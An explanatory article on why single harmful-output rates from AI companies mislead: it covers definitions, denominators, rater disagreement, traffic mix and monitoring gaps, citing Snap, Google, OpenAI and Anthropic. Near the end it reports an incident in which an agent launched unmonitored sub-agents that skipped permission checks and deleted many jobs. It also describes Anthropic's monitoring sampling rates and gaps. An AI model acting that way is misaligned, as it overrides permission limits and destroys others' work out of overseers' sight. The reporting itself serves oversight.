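# What a single low harmful-output rate reported by an AI company tells you

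## What is a harmful-output rate, and what gets counted as harmful?

A harmful-output rate is the number of an AI system's outputs that someone has judged harmful, divided by the number of outputs, conversations, users or queries considered. A deployer (a company that runs an AI system for users, whether or not it built the model) may publish one such rate as evidence that harm is rare. In April 2023, Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, announced that 0.01% of responses from its chatbot My AI were "non-conforming". In May 2024, Google gave a rate of under one in seven million for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results.

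Both figures may not measure what most readers would take "harmful" to mean. Each depends on choices about what to count, and a different choice can change the result by several orders of magnitude even if the system stays the same.

### How a deployer arrives at a percentage

Producing a harmful-output rate takes seven steps: define harm, choose the traffic, sample it, label the sample, count the harmful labels, divide by the sample size, and publish the result. The definition comes first because every later step depends on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes mapping out types of harm before measuring them, then asking outside mental health experts to review the definitions.

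Next, the deployer chooses which traffic to measure. Production traffic is real use of a released system, as opposed to test prompts. Its traffic mix, the shares of different kinds of users and requests, affects the rate a good deal. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about pets will give fewer dangerous answers than the same chatbot on a crisis line.

Suppose a deployer's system gives 50 million responses in a week and its staff draw 200,000 of them at random. Reading them all would take too long, so the staff run a classifier, an automated system (often a language model) that labels outputs as harmful or not. It flags 60 responses, and human reviewers read those and judge 20 to be harmful. The harmful-output rate is those 20 divided by the 200,000 sampled responses (the denominator), or 0.01%.

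Suppose the sample contained 40 harmful responses. The classifier caught 20 of them, so its recall, the share of harmful responses that it flags, was 50%. Only 20 of the 60 responses it flagged were harmful, so its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, was a third. It also flagged 40 of the 199,960 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The prevalence of harmful responses, meaning their true share of the sample, was also 0.02%, twice the figure the company published.

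The measured rate also depends on chance, because another random sample would have contained a different number of cases. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 20 cases in 200,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.015%. The top of the interval, called the upper bound, is the highest true rate compatible with the sample at that confidence level. The real rate of 0.02% lies outside the interval because the calculation accounts only for sampling chance and assumes every label is correct.

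It also treats the 200,000 responses as independent. Responses from the same long conversation tend to go wrong together, which lowers the effective sample size (the number of independent responses that would give the same precision).

### Three quantities that look alike

A tiny percentage next to the word "suicide" is easy to misread, because it might be any of three things:

- **Subject prevalence:** how often users raise a dangerous subject.
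- **Failure rate on the subject:** how often the system answers badly when they do.
- **Overall harmful-output rate:** how often a bad answer occurs in all traffic.

The overall rate follows from the other two, plus whatever goes wrong in the rest of the traffic:

overall rate = (subject prevalence × failure rate on the subject) + (share of other traffic × failure rate on other traffic)

OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. If the model answered 2% of those messages badly (an invented number) and every other message well, the overall harmful-output rate would be 0.001%, or one response in 100,000. If it answered all of those messages badly, the overall rate would still be only 0.05%, and a company could truthfully announce that 99.95% of responses were fine.

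OpenAI's publication shows how hard it can be to work out the rate of bad answers from the prevalence of a subject. The company gave the subject prevalence, 0.05%. It also estimated that new safeguards and an improved model had cut the rate of responses falling short of its desired behaviour on self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it did not give that rate in production traffic before or after the change. On a test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations, the new model scored 91% compliant, against 77% for its predecessor. The overall rate of bad answers about suicide remains unknown. It can't be calculated by multiplying the new model's 9% failure rate on the test by the 0.05% prevalence, because OpenAI picked test cases that were highly likely to draw bad answers and warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

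### Snap's 0.01%

Snap's figure is an overall rate. Snap released its My AI chatbot to paying subscribers in early 2023 and reported on it about six weeks later. Its staff had been reviewing queries and responses with "non-conforming" language, which Snap defined as "any text that includes references to" violence, illicit drug use, sexually explicit terms, child sexual abuse, bullying, hate speech, racism, misogyny, derogatory or biased statements, or the marginalizing of underrepresented groups. The most common non-conforming responses included My AI repeating inappropriate words from users' questions.

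This definition classifies replies by subject matter and vocabulary rather than by whether they do harm. Read literally, it would count a reply that told a teenager where to get help with a drug problem, because the reply refers to illicit drug use. It would miss a warm reply, in clean language, that encouraged a teenager to skip meals, because nothing in it is on the list. The list doesn't name suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, although a reviewer might file some such cases under violence.

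There is also reason to doubt that reviewers applied the definition as written. Snap listed movies and games among the most common topics of conversation. Many of these involve violence, and even a plain plot summary of a thriller mentions it. It would be surprising if only one response in 10,000 referred to violence. The reviewers, or a word filter, probably used a narrower test, but Snap did not describe one.

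Snap also didn't publish how many responses it examined, over which dates, or whether software or people made the final decision. Readers need the sample size to compute a confidence interval and the labelling method to estimate how many bad responses were missed. Snap documented its usage figures more fully. Footnotes in *Early Insights on My AI* give the dates of the data and explain that Snap extrapolated from a sample of messages.

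Fifteen days after the 0.01% announcement, Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) reported that 99.5% of My AI responses conform to the company's community guidelines. The Star's *Snap expands AI chatbot with ability to create images* (2023) attributes the number to Snap's analysis of My AI conversations, as described by its chief executive, Evan Spiegel. That leaves about 0.5% of responses that do not conform, which is 50 times the earlier rate. Subscribers were then sending nearly 2 million messages a day, so assuming one response to each, the earlier rate implies roughly 200 bad responses daily and the later one roughly 10,000.

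Snap did not explain the gap. The guidelines may cover more than the list of subjects did, or the second analysis may have used a different sample or a stricter classifier. Someone may have rounded down to a cautious number. My AI itself could also have become 50 times worse in two weeks, though that seems the least likely explanation. A reader who saw only one of the two figures could not have known that the other was possible.

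The most serious omission is severity. A response that echoes a swear word counts the same as one that endangers a child. Snap wrote in the April 4 post that it was adding OpenAI's moderation technology, which "will allow us to assess the severity" of potentially harmful content. The future tense suggests that Snap calculated the 0.01% without grading severity.

Responses counted together as "non-conforming" could differ widely in severity, as later allegations against Snap illustrate. In a complaint against the company, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) alleged that My AI gave detailed answers about getting pregnant to a test account with stated ages of 10 and 12. The complaint also reproduced a sexually suggestive reply from a chat where the user had claimed to be eight. It does not refute the 0.01% figure, because it came two years later and a few test chats cannot establish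 a frequency.

The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) announced that the agency had sent the Justice Department a complaint about the alleged risks of Snap's My AI chatbot to young users, but did not detail the harm. Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025) quotes a Snap spokesperson responding that the agency "lacks concrete evidence."

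### Google's one in seven million

Just after opening AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, Google reported content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an Overview, or about 0.000014%. In the same post, it conceded that "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" Overviews had appeared. People had been sharing screenshots of bad answers. Some were fake, according to Google, but others were real, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza and a reply that drew on satire to answer a question about how many rocks to eat.

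Google defined a violation as an Overview with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". An answer that is merely false does not obviously qualify. In the post, Google did not say whether the glue advice counted as a violation, and discussed it separately as an example of less-than-helpful advice from discussion forums. Google gave no number for accuracy, which was what people were complaining about. It wrote only that its tests put Overviews on par with featured snippets, an older search feature that also displays key information from web pages.

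*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an audit by outside researchers that illustrates the seven steps. The audit counted a claim as a failure if the Overview's cited pages did not support it. The sample was 55,393 trending Google queries collected over 40 days in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 returned an Overview. A language model split the Overviews into single factual claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. In 11.0% of the 98,020 resulting verdicts, the claim was unsupported. No cited page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of all verdicts, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another in 1.4%.

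They then checked the labelling, which neither Snap nor Google reported doing. Two people independently re-labelled 100 of the verdicts and then resolved their disagreements. The model's label matched theirs on 98, and both of its mistakes favoured Google.

The audit behind the 11.0% tests whether sources support a claim, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Weather queries did badly because Overviews used live data, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers' software read them. The software also skipped social media and video sites. If pages on those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The audit also used trending queries, which are not typical, and about half of them concerned sports.

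A second group, the AI startup Oumi, directly tested whether Google's AI Overviews were correct. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model.

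| Who measured | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Content-policy violation | Unique queries showing an Overview | Under 0.000014% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim that the cited pages do not support | Claims | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Overview with at least one such claim | Overviews | 58.1% |
| Oumi | Wrong answer to a SimpleQA question (February round) | Searches | 9% |

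These results don't contradict each other, because they come from counting different events. Google's number dates from 2024 and the rest from the 2026 tests, but two years of product changes cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide. Unsupported sentences, such as one about a basketball game, are far more common than obscene answers, and Google chose to count obscene answers. A search company has good reason to measure that rate, but it was irrelevant as a reply to people who had been told to put glue on pizza.

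### When experts disagree about what is harmful

Even with a careful definition, people can disagree about which responses are harmful. For its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. The experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. That is less impressive than it sounds, since two people who each called half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. But the evaluations concentrated on difficult conversations. Agreement would be close to total in a random sample of ChatGPT traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless.

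Near-total agreement between reviewers does little to show that a very low harmful-output rate is reliable. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses go to people in distress, and two clinicians judge those 1,000. They both call 700 acceptable and 50 undesirable, and they split on the other 250, so they agree on 75%. Assuming that nobody disputes the remaining 999,000 responses, the clinicians agree on 99.975% of the million. But the overall rate is 0.005% if a response counts as harmful only when both object, and 0.03%, six times as high, if one objection is enough.

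The choice of rule matters more as clear failures become rarer. If both clinicians had judged 600 of the 1,000 responses harmful and split on 250, the choice of rule would have moved the count from 600 to 850, an increase of about 40%. With only 50 clear failures, the disputed cases far outnumber them. Once a deployer has improved its model enough that clear failures are very rare, its rate depends mostly on how it settles disagreements between raters.

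Averaging the scores of more experts helps if their disagreement is random. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that the disagreement among three psychiatrists was not. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts on eight factors, using five-point scales. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal ideation.

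The psychiatrists' disagreement over how clearly each response acknowledged the limits of an AI shows how much a rate could depend on the rater. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of responses 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied with a suggestion to seek professional help, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a deployer counted scores of 2 or below as failures, the same 360 responses would have a failure rate of at least 92% by the first psychiatrist's standard and about zero by the second's. Both standards are defensible, and averaging the scores would give a result that matches neither.

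That is the most extreme factor in a study with three raters, and the reliability statistic also drops when responses are similar in quality, as answers from four leading models may well be. Other groups have done better. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, clinicians gave matching ratings only 36–48% of the time, depending on the question, but a later validation of the same test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reports agreement of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in adolescent mental health conversations, still concludes that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective, even though its clinicians went through two calibration sessions.

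When software does the labelling, somebody still has to decide whose standard it should match. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, the automated judge rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, while clinicians gave that rating to 46%. The clinicians called 7% of the behaviour actively damaging. The judge never used that label, so a deployer that relied on the judge to count damaging responses would have reported a rate of zero. In the later *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* validation, language-model judges agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but the clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

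## A rate per what: message, conversation, user or query?

Once a deployer has decided which responses count as harmful, it still has to decide what to divide their number by. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, who hold 4,000 conversations in a week and receive 20,000 responses. Ten of those responses, or 0.05%, are harmful. If all ten occurred in one conversation, 0.025% of conversations and 0.1% of users were affected. If they went to ten different users, 0.25% of conversations and 1% of users were affected.

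The rate per response is the same in both cases, but ten times as many people got a harmful answer in one of them. A company could honestly publish any of these percentages, and readers who don't check the denominator may take 0.05% of responses to mean 0.05% of people.

### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

In its October 2025 publication on sensitive conversations, OpenAI did something unusual and gave estimates per user and per message side by side:

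| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. Someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts adds to the message count but not to the user count, so comparing the two percentages reveals little about how many such messages each person sends. News reports can also mix up the units. The technology news site DIGIT reported the 0.05% of messages as a share of conversations, which could be higher or lower.

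All six percentages describe users and not ChatGPT's answers: someone who reveals a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% however the chatbot replies.

For replies in production traffic, OpenAI gave only relative changes. Besides the 65% cut in substandard responses about self-harm and suicide, it estimated that such responses fell by 65% in challenging mental health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A 65% cut could take a failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, but OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates for that result either. It did publish absolute scores for its automated tests, in which the new model was 92% compliant on mental health, against 27% for its predecessor, and 97% on emotional reliance, against 50%.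 Like the suicide test, these used deliberately difficult cases, so the scores don't carry over to ordinary traffic.

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Signs of emotional attachment appeared in 0.15% of users, also 1.2 million. OpenAI noted that the categories overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some people more than once. These are also not counts of people who are ill. OpenAI compared its detection to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

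The user base has since grown by half. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to a "collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who use products other than ChatGPT. Applying the old percentages to that figure gives 840,000 and 1.8 million people, but only if the percentages have stayed the same. OpenAI warned in 2025 that they "may change materially" as its methods and its users changed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people now use ChatGPT more often and the user base is more diverse. More frequent use would raise the share of users who send at least one worrying message in a week, even if the share of worrying messages stayed the same. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new user count, more than 900 million a week, but no new percentages.

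If all 1.2 billion people in the larger user base use ChatGPT, the number showing explicit signs of suicidal planning has grown unless their share has fallen from 0.15% to 0.10% or less.

### The chance of at least one event

A rate per message can be turned into a rate per user if the messages are independent, meaning that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. Call the chance of an event in a single message p. The chance that a message passes without one is 1 − p, and the chance that n messages all pass without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

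chance of at least one event in n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania gives p = 0.01%. If each user sends 20 messages a week, the formula gives 1 − 0.9999^20, or about 0.2% of users. OpenAI reported 0.07%, roughly a third of that, so the worrying messages must be clustered in fewer people than chance would produce. Users would send an average of 0.002 such messages each, and dividing that by the 0.0007 of users who sent any gives about three messages per affected user, whereas nearly all of them would have sent only one if the messages were independent.

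The assumption of 20 messages is, if anything, low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), whose opening is quoted in National Review, reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 each, which raises the predicted share of users affected to 0.26%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI's 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, but even a rate of 0.005% would mean that 0.1% of users were affected, at 20 messages each.

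When the harmful-output rate per message is very small, someone who sends 200 messages is almost exactly ten times as likely to get a harmful output as someone who sends 20. The share of users who get one therefore hardly depends on whether a minority sends most of the messages, unless those people send thousands a week.

A different counting rule could explain some of the gap. The calculation assumes that OpenAI counted a user as soon as one message showed possible signs, but OpenAI did not publish its rule. If it required stronger evidence to count a user than to count a message, the messages are less clustered than they look. Still, the figures for emotional attachment also suggest clustering. If those messages were spread independently across users, 0.6% of users would have at least one. OpenAI reported 0.15%, or about four messages for each affected user.

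More direct evidence comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. Most users triggered most of the classifiers in under 1% of their conversations, if ever. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. The study shows how unevenly a property of conversations can be distributed across people. It doesn't supply a rate of harm, because emotional cues aren't harmful outputs and heavy voice users aren't typical.

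Harmful answers probably also cluster, because a person in crisis tends to send several risky messages and the model may handle the later ones worse. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, it said ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

When harmful answers are concentrated among a few users, the average rate may not match any user's actual risk. Suppose that 99.9% of users never get a harmful answer, while for the remaining 0.1%, one answer in ten is harmful. The overall rate is 0.01% of answers, or one in 10,000. Over 20 answers, a person in the small group has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.9^20), while everyone else has no chance of getting one.

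Even without clustering, someone who receives 10,000 independent answers at a harmful-output rate of one in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. About 37% of such people would get none, 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more, for an average of one each. The chance is about 63% for any small rate p when the number of answers is 1/p. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three times as many answers, or 30,000 in this case.

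A user who sends 20 messages a week would need almost ten years to receive 10,000 answers, so a per-user rate also depends on the period it covers. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in one week. The share over a year would also be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people did each week and the user base was stable. The yearly share is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the weekly figure alone.

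### What a conversation rate can capture

Some harms don't appear in any single message. OpenAI has described signs of risk that are "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A chatbot that agrees a little too readily fifty times in a row can help someone build up a delusion without giving any reply that a reviewer would mark as dangerous.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for three forms of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions that depend on the user's values. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where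 this hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and excluded users with malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form.

Anthropic reported severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300. This category includes cases where Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The severe rates were lower for value judgments (one in 2,100) and actions (one in 6,000).

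These are rates of potential harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and involving actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). Both are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets something a week later has little reason to return to the conversation and tell Claude.

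The intervals don't account for labelling mistakes. In validation, the screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one grade of the human label more than 95% of the time, but on a four-grade scale it could still often confuse moderate with severe. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe, so grading even a modest share of moderate cases too high would noticeably inflate the severe rate. The researchers caution against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

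Counting by conversation also gives short and long conversations the same weight. In one group of severe cases, where Claude validated users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, conversations typically had 30 to 50 exchanges or more. If the average conversation had five exchanges (an invented number) and the severe ones had 50, 0.076% of conversations would contain 0.76% of all exchanges.

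Long conversations can also artificially raise a rate. Phang and colleagues point out that if one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, long conversations will collect more false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 0.5% of harmless conversations with five messages and 18% of those with 200. For their heavy voice users, they avoided this by having the classifier judge whole conversations.

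Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those conversations could come from nearly 76,000 people, or from a much smaller number who keep coming back. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it can't distinguish the two. Anthropic has suggested studying users as a next step, partly because its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

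Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are almost identical but measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of Claude conversations in which the AI might have distorted someone's beliefs. OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, however well ChatGPT answered them.

### Why unique queries are different

Google's figure of under one in 7 million used a different denominator, unique queries. That ordinarily means a query counts once no matter how many people type it, while a count of queries served includes every search.

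Suppose people type 7 million different queries ten times each, for 70 million searches in all, and one of those queries always returns a harmful answer. The rate is one in 7 million whether you count searches or unique queries. Now suppose a screenshot of that answer spreads and people search for the same words 70,000 times. If the query still returns the harmful answer, about one search in 1,000 now does so, but the rate per unique query is still one in 7 million.

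A rate per unique query can also overstate the rate per search. If only one person ever typed the harmful query, the rate per search would be about one in 70 million, ten times lower than the rate per unique query. Rare and oddly worded queries may well be the most likely to produce strange answers, and if so, Google's choice of denominator would make its product look worse. Which effect is larger depends on how often people typed the queries that went wrong, which Google didn't publish.

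The right denominator depends on what you want to measure. An engineer who wants to know how many different inputs produce harmful answers should count unique queries. Someone who wants to know how often people see a harmful answer should count every time the system displays one, as Meta does when it reports the share of content views on Facebook that break its rules.

### Dividing by risky conversations only

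All the denominators so far include a lot of traffic in which almost nothing could go wrong. A deployer can instead divide by only the risky conversations, such as those where a user mentions suicide. This gives a much larger percentage, which is usually a better guide to how the model behaves.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 4% of risky conversations, and these make up 0.1% of all conversations. If it gives no harmful answers in other conversations, the overall rate is 0.004%. The deployer then wins several large customers who use the model only for programming, and the total number of conversations doubles. The overall rate falls to 0.002%, although people in distress get the same answers as before. If the model had also become twice as bad at handling risky conversations, the overall rate would have stayed at 0.004% and the deployer could have reported no change. The deployer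 would have seen the problem only in the rate among risky conversations, which would have risen from 4% to 8%.

Rates can differ widely by topic. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some form. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Anthropic's published rates for each form imply an overall rate between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how often the forms overlap. The rate for relationships and lifestyle was therefore at least four times the overall rate.

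A failure rate among risky conversations depends on what the deployer counts as risky. If the deployer widens the category to include every mention of a bad day, it adds thousands of easy cases and the rate drops. A more worrying problem is that a classifier usually has to find the risky conversations, and the failures it is most likely to miss are those where the chatbot also missed the risk. If a user hints at suicide so indirectly that neither the classifier nor the chatbot detects it, the chatbot may answer badly and the conversation won't be counted in the rate.

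You also can't tell from this rate how many people are affected unless the deployer publishes the amount of risky traffic. OpenAI published that amount for production traffic, but not the failure rate. It put the share of messages involving psychosis or mania at 0.01%, which is about 1.8 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week. If ChatGPT answered 1% of those badly, it would give 18,000 bad answers a week. At 10%, it would give 180,000.

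## Which traffic was counted, and which was left out?

An overall harmful-output rate is an average of the failure rates for many kinds of traffic, such as coding questions, homework and conversations about suicide, with each rate weighted by that kind's share of the traffic.

Suppose 1% of a deployer's traffic is sensitive, and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of that traffic and 0.001% of everything else. The sensitive traffic adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate and the rest adds about 0.001, for a total of about 0.021%. The sensitive traffic therefore accounts for about 95% of the harmful answers.

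Halving the share of sensitive traffic to 0.5% would cut the overall rate to about 0.011% without making the model any safer. The share might fall that much just because the deployer drew its sample in exam season, when students were sending more homework questions.

A change in the mix of traffic can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model fails on 1.5% of sensitive traffic instead of 2%, and on 0.0005% of the rest instead of 0.001%. Users like it and bring it more of their personal problems, so the sensitive share doubles from 1% to 2%. The overall rate rises from 0.021% to 0.030%, even though the new model fails less often on both kinds of traffic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

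The usual remedy is standardisation, applying both models' failure rates to the same mix of traffic. With the sensitive share held at 1%, the new model's overall rate is about 0.015%, a quarter lower than the old one's. Replaying past conversations with a new model has a similar effect, since both models then face the same traffic. Outsiders can't standardise a single published rate, because they need the share and failure rate for each kind of traffic.

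### Groups that an average can hide

An overall rate limits how high any one group's rate can be, but the limit is looser for smaller groups. A group can't receive more harmful answers than everyone combined, so its rate is at most the overall rate divided by its share of the traffic. If the overall rate is 0.021%, a group with 10% of the traffic has a rate of at most 0.21%, a group with 1% has at most 2.1%, and a group with 0.1% has at most 21%.

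Those ceilings assume that nobody outside the group ever gets a harmful answer. In a less extreme case, minors might account for 3% of the traffic and get harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.015% for adults. The overall rate would still be about 0.021%, even though minors would face 13 times the adult rate.

Snap reported a rate of 0.01% but gave no separate rate for teenagers, which matters because the FTC's later complaint concerned young users. If teenagers sent a tenth of My AI's messages, their rate could have been as high as 0.1%.

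An average can also hide a higher rate of harmful answers for speakers of less-used languages. Models usually learn from much less text in those languages and may answer less safely, and a classifier with the same weakness may miss more of the harmful answers. The average may also understate the risk to people in very long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

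Published breakdowns by age, language or conversation length are hard to find. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does break down results by type of harm, comparing the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on 13 sets of difficult test conversations. The results show how much an average can conceal:

| Test category | Failure rate, August model | Failure rate, October model |
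|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Simple average of all 13 | 25.4% | 12.2% |

The average failure rate halved, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from mental health and emotional reliance, which the October update was designed to address. The October model still failed nearly three in ten of the tests on threatening harassment. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on extremism, though a change that small could be due to chance.

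### Traffic that nobody checked

A breakdown can only cover traffic that the deployer examined. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large gap in its monitoring. The company uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, citing the company's risk report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic conceded that many of the checks were inadequate.

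A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged. Someone counting flags in the logs would have found none from these platforms, just as they would if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered information with both harmless and harmful uses.

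That is fairly reassuring about the 133 million exchanges, but dividing 62 by 133 million doesn't give a harmful-output rate, even though the result, about one in 2 million, looks like a figure a company might publish. A transcript can contain many exchanges, and Sonnet 5 looked at what people had typed, not at the models' answers.

Anthropic took the discovery as a sign of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, from February, had not considered the feedback platforms. The company has now raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

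The failure rate in monitored traffic can't be used to infer the rate in unmonitored traffic, which could be anything. Suppose a deployer monitors 80 million of its 100 million exchanges and finds 8,000 harmful answers, a rate of 0.01%. If the other 20 million exchanges are ten times as bad, they contain another 20,000 harmful answers, and the overall rate is 0.028%. If the deployer instead divided the 8,000 by all 100 million exchanges, it would get 0.008%, which is even less accurate because it counts every unchecked answer as harmless.

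When the published rate is tiny, even a small gap in monitoring can matter. If a deployer monitors 99.9% of its traffic and finds a harmful-output rate of 0.01%, the overall rate could in theory be as high as 0.11%. That would require every unmonitored answer to be harmful, which is not realistic for ordinary traffic. It is more useful to ask how high the rate in the unmonitored traffic would have to be for the overall rate to be double the published one. It would have to be six times the monitored rate if 20% of traffic is unmonitored, and about 100 times if 1% is.

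In the first example, the sensitive traffic failed 2,000 times as often as the rest, so a factor of 100 is plausible. The effect of the missing 1% depends on whether it is a random slice of the traffic or mostly one risky kind.

A company may discover failures outside its monitoring only through the damage they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an open-ended task to an agent, a model that acts through software tools, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only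 its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Even within monitored traffic, deployers check some parts much more closely than others. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the rates at which Anthropic samples its staff's use of Claude. The company checks 25% of the prompts and answers in which its most common coding agents might take an impactful action, and 0.2% of other internal requests that come from software and show signs of tool use. It also samples 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently, and leaves out some uses that don't involve coding.

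Anthropic uses monitors to detect misbehaviour by the AI, such as sabotage, but uneven sampling complicates a harmful-output rate in the same way. Ten confirmed cases suggest about 40 in all if 25% of the traffic was sampled, but about 5,000 if only 0.2% was. A deployer has to divide each count by its sampling rate before adding them, or it will badly underestimate the problem in the traffic it sampled less.

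### What privacy and contracts leave out

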